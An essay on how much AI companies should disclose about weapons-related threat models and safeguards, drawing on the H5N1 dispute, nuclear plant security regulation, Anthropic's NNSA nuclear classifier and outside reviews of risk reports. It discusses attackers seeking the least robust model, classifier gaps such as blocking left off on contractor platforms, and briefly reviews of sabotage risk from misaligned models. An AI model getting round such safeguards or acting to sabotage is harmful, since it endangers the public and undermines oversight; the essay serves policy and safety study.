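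Publishing robustness results could still show attackers which company's model is easiest to misuse. Someone who tries five chatbots in turn may trigger five monitoring systems, but a public ranking would let them go straight to the weakest. The risk is serious when a model has a severe weakness that its developer hasn't fixed, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing undue attention to such models. It is less serious once the developer has fixed the weakness, or when outside testers have already published comparisons. The case for hiding weapon routes therefore doesn't justify hiding robustness results.

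Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. Publishing a poor robustness score could hurt a company's business without harming security. In his 2001 draft, Swire argues that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society.

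### The case for publishing more

Secrecy can keep mistakes from being found. Lewis and colleagues recount that in 2013 researchers reported a new variety of a dangerous toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. An error in a company's threat model could go unnoticed in the same way and make the safeguards too weak or too strict.

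But the correction came from laboratories that had received samples, so fairly narrow sharing was enough. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note that telling one key researcher about an idea can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing it while avoiding most of the risk. This is a strong argument for confidential review, but it is weaker when the company doesn't know whose knowledge it is missing, or when the experts it trusts already advise its competitors and share the same blind spots.

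Publication would also let rival companies adopt the same assumptions. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that the few published biosecurity studies of AI models test for different risks and make different assumptions about which threats to guard against. In the earlier hypothetical example, two companies with identical safeguards made opposite release decisions because they assumed different amounts of uplift. If both had published their assumptions, they would at least have known why they disagreed.

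Companies could exchange this information privately, which would make their results easier to compare. But if they shared a threat model, they would all copy its mistakes. The public also still couldn't tell whether the companies had agreed on the most careful assumptions or the most convenient ones.

DNA suppliers and health agencies could use a company's threat model to prepare for attacks. In 2001, Australian researchers published an experiment in which a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice. Some critics thought the paper was too dangerous to publish. Other experts thought it had helped by showing that a vaccine might not be enough against a related human disease and by prompting work on drugs.

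Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that specific warnings often change what defenders should do. Better indoor air and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly would protect against many threats, so they are worth pursuing with or without a specific warning. A company can also warn a supplier privately. However, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's account of Swire's model, secrecy works best when defenders can identify one another and someone has the authority to put better defences in place. DNA suppliers are separate businesses, and some don't screen their orders adequately. A public warning in general terms might reach suppliers that a private one would miss, and would put pressure on those that had ignored the problem.

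Scientists whose requests a classifier blocks could argue that a particular restriction makes nobody safer if they knew which topics the company restricts and why. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology blocks, outsiders could not compare either the old or the new blocks with a detailed threat model. But a complete list of restricted topics would show what the company's experts consider most dangerous, which creates an attention hazard. Broad headings such as virology and toxicology carry little of that risk. If a scientist disputes a narrower restriction, the company could explain its reasons privately after checking who the scientist is.

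A company that published its assumptions could not later relax them without outsiders noticing. In the worked example, a lower estimate of attackers' baseline chance of success sharply reduced the share of attempts that safeguards had to stop. A company under commercial pressure could, in good faith, lower an unpublished estimate without outsiders knowing.

Attackers would learn very little from such an estimate. A better objection to publishing these estimates is that they are highly uncertain and could seem more precise than they are. A company might even avoid making them if it expected critics to hold every revision against it. Publishing ranges and explaining each change would largely address these problems. Anthropic already explains changes to the wording of its thresholds in a public changelog, and it could do the same for changes to its estimates.

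### The H5N1 dispute

A dispute over influenza research in 2011 and 2012 tested whether scientists could publish a finding while hiding its dangerous details. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in the Netherlands had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. The natural virus was often lethal in people but did not spread reliably between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

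The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the two papers' main findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to Lewis and colleagues, opponents of publication feared that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for an attacker to create a dangerous strain.

Supporters of publication argued that scientists who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Each mutation already existed in natural strains, although no single strain had all of them, so the virus might have been evolving toward the full set anyway. The World Health Organization counted 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1 between 2003 and early 2018, 454 of them fatal. Hiding the details might therefore have hindered terrorists but also made a natural pandemic harder to spot.

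Redaction could have satisfied both sides only if the scientists monitoring the virus could still get the missing details. Despite many meetings among American and Dutch officials, the World Health Organization and professional societies, nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. The Dutch government also tried to use export controls. The journals eventually published both papers in full. A moratorium paused this type of research, and US policy later added checks on proposed experiments before funding.

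This outcome shows how hard it is to make something secret at a late stage. Fouchier had already presented the work at a conference, and the controversy showed potential attackers that the missing details were worth having. The outcome doesn't prove that publication was right, and Lewis and colleagues describe the arguments as largely unresolved.

AI companies have an easier task in some ways, because a threat model starts out inside the company and fewer people need its most dangerous details than need to monitor influenza. But the company has to set up a way to share those details before anyone needs them. It should also be at least as open about what it withholds as people were in the influenza dispute. The public knew then what kind of information the board wanted to remove, who had asked for this and why, but readers can learn none of this from a heading that reads only "Appendix redacted".

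### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, made a preliminary scheme that sorts information from biological safety tests into three tiers according to who should see it. The scheme draws on expert discussions and the early thinking of the group's member companies. As a precaution, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create a hazard.

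| Tier | Who sees the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, safe examples of tasks, main results and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how testers enhanced the model |
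| 3 | Parties responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

How widely a company should share a test result can depend on the result. The company should normally name the models it tested, but not if this would lead attackers to an exploitable weakness. It can share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. For very high-magnitude threats, the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping fully specified threat models mostly private, even within trusted networks.

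The scheme's main weakness for judging safeguards is that it treats a fully specified threat model as a single item. A company could cite that item to withhold the entire model, including its assumptions about the class of attacker and the amount of harm, although the scheme doesn't require this. STREAM's example of a small, modestly funded group shows that a company can publish a useful threat model without specifying it fully. The Forum doesn't define what a public version should contain.

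The Forum also reports that some experts think companies should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish only something general, such as the overall risk level. This is sensible for dangerous capability results. But once a model crosses a threshold, the company also begins to rely on its safeguards, and the scheme includes little guidance on what to publish about them beyond the risk level before and after they are applied.

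### Sorting a threat model layer by layer

A company can decide separately whether to disclose each layer of its threat model, instead of disclosing all of it or none. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the arguments above and on the assumption that an attacker already has internet access.

| Layer | Use to an attacker | Use to a critic | Who could safely see it |
|---|---|---|---|
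| Actor class, such as novices or expert teams | Almost none, because attackers know their own skills | High: identifies whom the safeguards should stop | The public |
| Assumed numbers | Low for overall estimates, higher for the chance of success at each step of a named route | High: needed to calculate how strong the safeguards must be | The public for overall ranges, reviewers for individual steps |
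| Harm scale | Low, unless the company links it to a particular agent | High: shows which disasters the company is trying to prevent | The public |
| General bottleneck, such as materials or bench skill | Low, because experts already discuss it openly | High: shows whether the tests cover the step that matters | The public |
| Specific agents | High: an expert ranking shortens the search | Moderate for specialists, low for most others | Vetted specialists and government agencies |
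| Protocols | Very high | Low, except for checking technical tests | A few specialists with a clear need |
| Topics covered by safeguards | Low for broad headings, high for a detailed list | High: reveals over-broad blocks and neglected weapon classes | The public for headings, reviewers for the list |
| Robustness results | Low for overall results, high for working methods | High: shows whether the safeguards meet the requirement | The public for results once the company has fixed serious weaknesses, testers and the company for methods |
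| Open gaps | High until someone closes them | High: shows what the company's safety claim leaves out | People who can close them, and the public in general terms |
| Past incidents | Low for summaries, higher if they include methods or detection rules | High: gives evidence about real users | The public for summaries, authorities for full records |

When a company withholds the names of agents, critics lose less than they might expect. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing AI models for dangerous capabilities rather than for whether they help with particular pathogens, partly because fixed lists of pathogens miss new threats and can create a false sense of security. A company that followed this advice could tell the public which broad capabilities it tests for and let specialists check the details.

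Unfixed gaps are the hardest details to sort, because the same fact can be very useful to both attackers and the public. Bakerlee and Alexanian consider it safe to mention that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders adequately, but they would treat a list of those suppliers as an information hazard. The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. When Anthropic admitted in February that its strongest classifiers left some uses uncovered, readers learned about an important limitation without getting a list of those uses.

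Publishing the broad topics would also make neglected ones easier to notice. Sofi (2026) argues in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that developers focus on pandemics and don't typically publish whether their models could help with a chemical attack. Amazon's study of all four weapon classes is an exception. An attacker might notice the same omissions, but a missing test result doesn't mean the model lacks safeguards. Sofi wants companies to submit their weapons evaluations to outside experts, which would reduce this risk but leave the public dependent on the experts' conclusions.

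How much is safe to publish also depends on whether the weapon is already known. Bakerlee and Alexanian were comfortable with public discussion of how well 2024 language models could explain known biological weapons, including the published methods for measuring this. They were more cautious about information on a model's ability to devise new ones. A company could therefore publish more about its threat model for known weapons than for new ones, where a single example might give an attacker an idea nobody had discussed before.

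Finally, a company has to check the layers together, because the general bottleneck, the success rate at each step and a detailed list of restricted topics might combine to let a reader reconstruct a route that the company had removed. The puzzle that Lewis and colleagues describe also changes over time, as a missing piece may become easier to find or a technique may become cheaper. A capable AI model might help a reader fill in an outline that was harmless when the company published it. The company can't withdraw details that attackers have already copied, but it can release more later if the danger turns out to be small.

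## Nuclear security, where the threat model is secret by law

An AI company decides how much of its biological threat model to keep from the public, but for nuclear weapons the US government decides, and it keeps the most important part from the company as well. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing and making nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it comes into existence, without an official having to classify it. The government has long held that this rule covers even people who work out the details without seeing a government document.

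Legal secrecy makes it hard for a company to test its own model for nuclear risks. A company can test whether a model can help with a virus by hiring virologists, writing questions from published papers and grading the answers. The same test for a warhead would require questions and correct answers that the company may not lawfully hold without government clearance. An uncleared employee couldn't tell whether the model's answer was right, and a cleared expert who recognised a correct detail couldn't confirm it to that employee.

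Some private firms hold classified nuclear information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026), which licenses US nuclear plants, has rules on clearances and safekeeping for licensees that need such information. Anthropic instead brought its model to the government's experts.

### A classifier built from a government list

From April 2024, staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first such test of a leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

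These tests led to a nuclear classifier that Anthropic announced on 21 August 2025, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

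The need to protect both the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users made testing awkward. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

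Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, a classifier with a 3 per cent false-positive rate could still have flagged none of them by chance.

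Real users rarely ask about nuclear weapons, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear topics and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier that caught 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. Anthropic saw false alarms after launch, when events in the Middle East prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know it was running. It was then an experimental addition that monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

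The test scores measure how well the classifier reproduces the NNSA's labels. If the NNSA's list omits a route to a weapon, the classifier will probably miss it too, and neither Anthropic nor the public can check the list against the secret knowledge behind it. The announcement also left out what the NNSA had learned about the models' nuclear abilities, so readers can't tell how much danger the classifier must guard against.

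Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Participation was voluntary, and the announcement named no other company that had agreed to take part.

### Radiological weapons

Secrecy doesn't explain why companies publish so little about radiological weapons, because spreading radioactive material doesn't require a warhead design, so a company can test its model with specialists from outside the weapons programme. For Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues recruited 11 radiological experts, who could qualify through advanced PhD training, specific weapons expertise or decades of technical work at reactors. Before Amazon's fixes, the model-assisted radiological plans had an estimated 23 per cent chance of leading to the release of the material on the study's measure, compared with 11 per cent for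 the chemical plans and 7 per cent for the biological ones.

In the nuclear part of the same study, participants planned how to smuggle nuclear material across a border, but none of them worked on weapon design. Amazon's finding of no material nuclear uplift therefore doesn't show whether the model could help someone design a weapon.

Apart from Amazon's fixes, there is little public detail on radiological safeguards. Anthropic's description of its nuclear classifier mentions weapons development but not the spreading of radioactive material. The company says it left radiological weapons out of its thresholds because materials are the main obstacle. Scale probably matters as well. Amazon's scenarios involved attacks with at least 100 casualties, while Anthropic gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A threshold designed for harm on that scale could miss a radiological attack,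 however much the model helped.

### The threat that power plants must defend against

Security regulation of US nuclear power plants is the closest precedent for a secret threat model that private companies have to meet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an attack that every plant must be able to withstand, called the design basis threat. It covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The NRC issued the first version in the late 1970s, added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, and revised the threat again in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit for Congress, traces the 2003 revision from the first intelligence reports to the mock attacks on plants.

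The NRC relies on other agencies for intelligence. Its threat staff read their reports and judge whether a weapon or tactic seen elsewhere could plausibly be used against an American plant. They exclude any that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they consider who has used the weapon, how easy it is to get, whether the attack happened in a stable country or a civil war, and how well guarded the target was. Hardly any of the intelligence concerned nuclear plants, so the staff based the assumed number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells around the world.

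In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to federal agencies, state authorities, plant owners and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry. The NEI objected that some sites were too small to keep a vehicle bomb of the proposed size at a safe distance. It also estimated that defending against one of the listed weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the NEI had suggested and dropped several weapons. They kept a violent insider on the list despite the NEI's objection, along with a weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s.

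The NRC's commissioners then voted to remove that weapon and one other, and to reduce the weight of equipment that each attacker could carry. They kept the insider but let plants use background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations to make one less likely. They held that private guards can't reasonably be expected to defend against everything, and that the government is mainly responsible for threats such as attacks from the air. The design basis threat is therefore the attack that the NRC requires a plant's owner to defend against, rather than the worst attack it can imagine.

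The public regulation described the attackers only in general terms, as several well-trained people with hand-carried weapons and inside help. Plant owners received the details in orders that the NRC doesn't release. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the rule with public comment and consider 12 factors (Congressional Research Service, 2008). According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the public text of that revision assumes attackers who are willing to die, can work in more than one team and may arrive by water. The public could therefore debate whether plants should prepare for an attack by boat without learning how many attackers the NRC had assumed.

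### Testing plants with mock attacks

Each plant writes a security plan for the NRC to approve, and a professional team of mock attackers tests the plant's defences, typically in three exercises over three days. The team tries to reach equipment whose destruction would release radiation. It may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Passing shows that a plant meets the standard, but the exercises don't test whether it could stop a stronger attack.

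By November 2005 the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites this way. At one site, attackers got into the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether the guards had hit the attackers first. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant passed a second inspection. The auditors also saw ways that guards could learn too much in advance. In the exercises they watched, the attack usually began soon after the agreed start time, and during a safety check one employee made gestures that may have given away the targets.

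The NRC is giving plant owners a larger role in these tests. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Plant owners will run the exercises, while the NRC chooses the target and observes. The agency will also stop labelling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective", which an official said had encouraged a win-or-lose mentality. Plants may become more willing to try difficult scenarios, but outsiders who can't see the details will lose one of the few simple inspection results available to them.

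In June the agency also proposed replacing many detailed security rules with performance requirements. It estimated that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and work hours, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Ho Nieh, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflected past threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists countered in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their protection.

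### An outside verdict on a secret threat

For its 2006 audit, the Government Accountability Office had access to material the public still can't see. Its auditors read the staff's threat reports and the commissioners' written votes, interviewed three of the four commissioners who had made the decision, and watched three mock-attack inspections. The NRC blacked out other agencies' classified information in some documents. When the auditors asked for selected passages, all the agencies but one agreed to release them. The auditors also compared the design basis threat with the one the Department of Energy used for its own similar sites, and found the NRC's was generally less demanding.

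The auditors issued a public report and a classified version with more detail about the threat and the plants. They called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined" but found two faults. The threat staff had analysed intelligence and listened to the industry at the same time, and had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence hadn't changed. The auditors concluded that this process created the appearance of industry influence, but not that the industry had dictated the result. The commissioners also had no explicit criteria for deciding what private guards could reasonably be expected to handle. One commissioner thought the two removed weapons were typical of an enemy state, which plants aren't responsible for defending against, while another wanted more study of whether guards could defend against them.

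In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) rejected "any implication of arbitrariness". It argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' judgement too much, and that their votes and memoranda already explained the decision. It had combined threat analysis with industry comment to act quickly after the 2001 attacks, and had since returned to doing them in sequence. The auditors weren't satisfied, because the memorandum on the decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons. In a follow-up, the Government Accountability Office reported that the NRC had assigned the first evaluation of industry comments to a different branch.

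This is close to what critics of AI companies want. The public learned who had objected to which parts of the threat, who had changed them and how well they had explained the changes, while the threat itself stayed secret. But the audit appeared almost three years after the decision, and readers still couldn't judge whether the missing weapons mattered. The audit's findings were also easy to overstate. Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Congress the audit detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence", although the auditors had raised this only as a possibility.

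### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also inspects nuclear plants, but for safe operation rather than defence against attackers. The industry founded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, on the recommendation of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry didn't create it to replace the NRC.

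INPO's evaluation teams include staff from other plants, and their reports are confidential. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, plants pay attention anyway because their ratings affect their insurance premiums and coverage, and because INPO can take a complaint to the company's board, which may replace executives. Pressure from INPO can also lead to a shutdown. Some members resisted in the first five years, and in response, a review by senior executives gave INPO more authority.

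In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman as calling the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Companies accept it partly because one accident could ruin them all. They also save money, because better-run plants have fewer emergency shutdowns, and recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million.

*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 account of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, examines both INPO and the NRC. Its publisher describes the book as detailing "the surprising success of self-regulation". Because the NRC regulated the industry throughout, it is hard to say how much of that success INPO could have achieved alone. Ellis, a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not sufficient" in a presentation. When a White House commission considered a similar body for the oil industry in 2010, the commission's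 co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

Even with that support, INPO has missed serious problems. Lochbaum (2008) argues that because INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, a plant must fall below them before it breaks the NRC's rules. If INPO's enforcement worked, it would correct a declining plant before that happened. It did not at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had a near miss and then stayed shut for more than a year.

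New companies are also less certain to join. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason to reduce inspections, although a voluntary body's influence depends partly on the possibility of government action.

### Which of these conditions AI companies have

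| Condition | Nuclear plants | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| A common threat to defend against | The NRC sets it for every plant | Each company writes its own |
| A required level of protection | A condition of the operating licence | None for CBRN safeguards |
| Tests against a defined attacker | Mock attacks limited to the design basis threat | Many tests, but no agreed attacker |
| An outsider who can see the secrets | The Government Accountability Office in 2006, with a published verdict | For nuclear risks, the NNSA tested Claude and Anthropic published the classifier's scores |
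| Inspection by peers | INPO, with confidential ratings | The Frontier Model Forum shares threat information, but its safeguard documents don't provide for rating members |
| Pressure from insurers | INPO's ratings affect premiums and coverage | No common safeguard rating for insurers to use |
| A shared interest in avoiding disaster | Strong | Probably present, but weakened by competition |

The agreed attacker may be the easiest of these to copy. To take an invented example, a public rule could require safeguards to withstand five people with science degrees who have six months and can open 20 accounts. A confidential part could specify the jailbreak methods the attackers know and the weapons questions they need answered. Testers with those same resources could then try to get past each company's safeguards, and the results would be comparable.

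Someone would also have to take responsibility for attackers beyond that limit. The NRC left attacks from the air out of the design basis threat, but it assigned defense against them mainly to the federal government. Anthropic's 2025 decision to remove sophisticated insiders from its security standard didn't give anyone outside the company a duty to defend against them.

Financial incentives to follow voluntary standards may be harder to arrange for AI companies than for nuclear plants. A plant that follows INPO's advice tends to run for more of the year and earn more. An AI company that tightens its weapons safeguards usually blocks more legitimate biology as well, and may lose the customers doing that work to a competitor with looser filters.

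## Outside review of material that stays secret

The 2006 audit of the nuclear plant threat worked because the auditors reported to Congress and the agency they examined could not choose different ones. An AI company that wants an outside review of a secret threat model has to invite the reviewer and decide what to share. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company would do this, most recently in the July 2026 version.

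### What Anthropic may remove, and who still reads it

Anthropic says its reasons for cutting text from the public version of a risk report "include but are not limited to" trade secrets, public safety, personal privacy and legal duties such as export controls. Unless the company explains a cut in a weapons section, readers can't tell whether Anthropic made it to keep information from attackers or from competitors.

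Since July the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. The company only "aims" to give a brief reason, and warns that the reason will often be very general. It says its February report already met the new standard, though the contents page gives no reason for the entry "Appendix redacted".

Several groups of people see more than the public does:

| Reader | What they receive |
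|---|---|
| The public | A version with cuts on any of the grounds above |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted version |
| At least 200 employees | The complete report |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and the internal feedback on it |
| Outside reviewers, if there is a review | Every section, possibly divided among several reviewers, with cuts only for legal reasons |

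Before July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the complete report. Anthropic narrowed access because some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share throughout a fast-growing company.

Two hundred readers are still a real check, because many people could notice if the public version misrepresented the full one. They can complain anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But they all work for the company, and most of them are probably not weapons specialists. They are more likely to notice that a report leaves out an embarrassing incident than that it underestimates how much a model would help someone grow a virus.

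### How a reviewer can vouch for hidden text

Under the policy, an outside reviewer publishes a report on Anthropic's analysis. It covers whether the risk report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and what would reduce the risk further. The reviewer also assesses what kind of material was redacted, whether the stated reasons hold up, and whether the redactions strike a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's.

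Suppose a company writes that its model helps with three steps of a redacted process and at most doubles an attacker's chance of success. A reviewer who has read the redacted text could say that it names a pathogen and a technique, and that both should stay secret. The reviewer could add that the model also helps with a fourth step, so the chance of success might quadruple. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this exchange, but the public would learn that, by the earlier formula for added harm, the danger without safeguards could be three times what the company assumed.

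Reviewers also have to say whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the company. Otherwise, readers could not tell whether a disagreement was about public evidence or redacted material.

Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, such as the size of a model or matters of national security. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

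The timing of the review limits the reviewers' influence. Anthropic gives them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for their public comments within 30 days. Not every new model comes with a risk report, so people may have been using a model for some time before a reviewer comments on it. The company wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it hasn't committed to this. Either way, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, and a critical review doesn't oblige them to withdraw a model.

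### When a review is compulsory

Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review of a risk report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

The second condition is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic could black out most of the biological section of a report on a model that had crossed even the threshold for novel weapons, and the policy would not require anyone outside the company to read it. As of the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, so it had not reached the research threshold.

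The automated research threshold is an odd trigger for compulsory outside review. Public safety gives a company its best reason to keep the sections on biological and chemical weapons secret, so readers most need outside review of those sections. Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. That could justify starting small, but it doesn't explain why a company should start with automated research. Once a model crosses the research threshold, a compulsory review would cover every section of the report, including the ones on weapons.

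The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of Anthropic's directors, can fill the gap. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request a review of a whole risk report or of particular sections, so it could ask for a review of the weapons section alone. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. But the policy allows the review to be private, so the public might learn nothing from it even if it reassured the Trust.

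The Trust had not requested a review when Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thought the Trust should request one for the next report at the latest.

### What invited reviewers have done

Most experience with this kind of review so far comes from METR and concerns risks other than weapons. In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic (2025) had removed text it expected would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without these cuts, obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on Anthropic's redaction decisions.

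Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. Such revisions let a company correct a mistake before anyone relies on it, but they can also hide how serious the mistake was, since the public sees only the improved version. METR partly addressed this problem by describing the process in an appendix.

METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using a version with five passages that the public could not read. Anthropic also gave METR the draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In addition, METR used outside research, its own earlier measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and preliminary results from tests it had not released. A reviewer with independent measurements is harder to mislead, because the company's account has to fit results the company didn't produce.

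An invited reviewer can disagree in public, as METR did in its next review. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote a second review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised a third if the published changes differed in a way that affected its opinion. Readers can compare the first two reviews, each of which has an appendix on how the versions differ.

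In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers try to mark every conclusion that draws on non-public evidence. Readers then know which conclusions they have to take on trust and can check the rest themselves. The same practice would suit a review of CBRN risks, where the reviewer might rely on secret evidence to estimate uplift but on public evidence to claim that a classifier is easy to bypass.

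SecureBio has extended the approach to weapons in a pilot review of the chemical and biological part of an Anthropic risk report. In the arrangement SecureBio describes, an assessor gets all the non-public data behind the company's decision, asks follow-up questions and then publishes a conclusion about the risk.

SecureBio has the right expertise, but it shows how hard it is to find a reviewer with no connection to the work. The unofficial online digest *SecureBio* lists several tests that the organisation helped develop for Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. They include a virology test and a test of whether a model can help evade the checks on DNA orders. If SecureBio reviewed a decision that rested on those tests, it would partly be judging its own work. It might be well placed to explain the scores, but less likely to conclude that the tests were the wrong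 ones.

### Reviewing a weapons decision from public evidence

In September 2026, a group of outside researchers used only what Anthropic had published to assess its decision that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons.

They agreed that the model was probably below the threshold but objected that the evidence was thin. Much of the decision depended on the opinions of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had assessed how much the model would help with chemical weapons. With so few people, one lenient or severe grader could change the overall impression.

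The researchers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing genetic sequences, underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two or three hours on it, which would cost between $300 and $750 at the pay the researchers assumed for a specialist. The model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of text that would cost about $50. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so an attacker who spent more might get better results than Anthropic did. The researchers couldn't test this suspicion, but someone with access to the model could have raised the allowance and run the test again.

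That is the main difference between the two kinds of review. People working from public evidence can find a weak argument or an unfair comparison, and anyone can check their reasoning. They don't depend on the company's goodwill and can publish whenever they want. But they can't tell whether the company withheld a good explanation for an unexplained result. They also can't read the experts' full comments, which were the most important evidence in this case.

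The researchers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had given outside organisations a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for dangers such as autonomous action, but had disclosed no comparable outside check for chemical and biological weapons. They wanted one for every major release. Anthropic's policy would not provide this even if the Trust requested a review of every risk report, because models come out between reports.

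### What a reviewer of a report can miss

In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed a failure that a review of the previous report would probably not have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of flagged messages.

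Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it went back through the transcripts. But it admitted that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also thought the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

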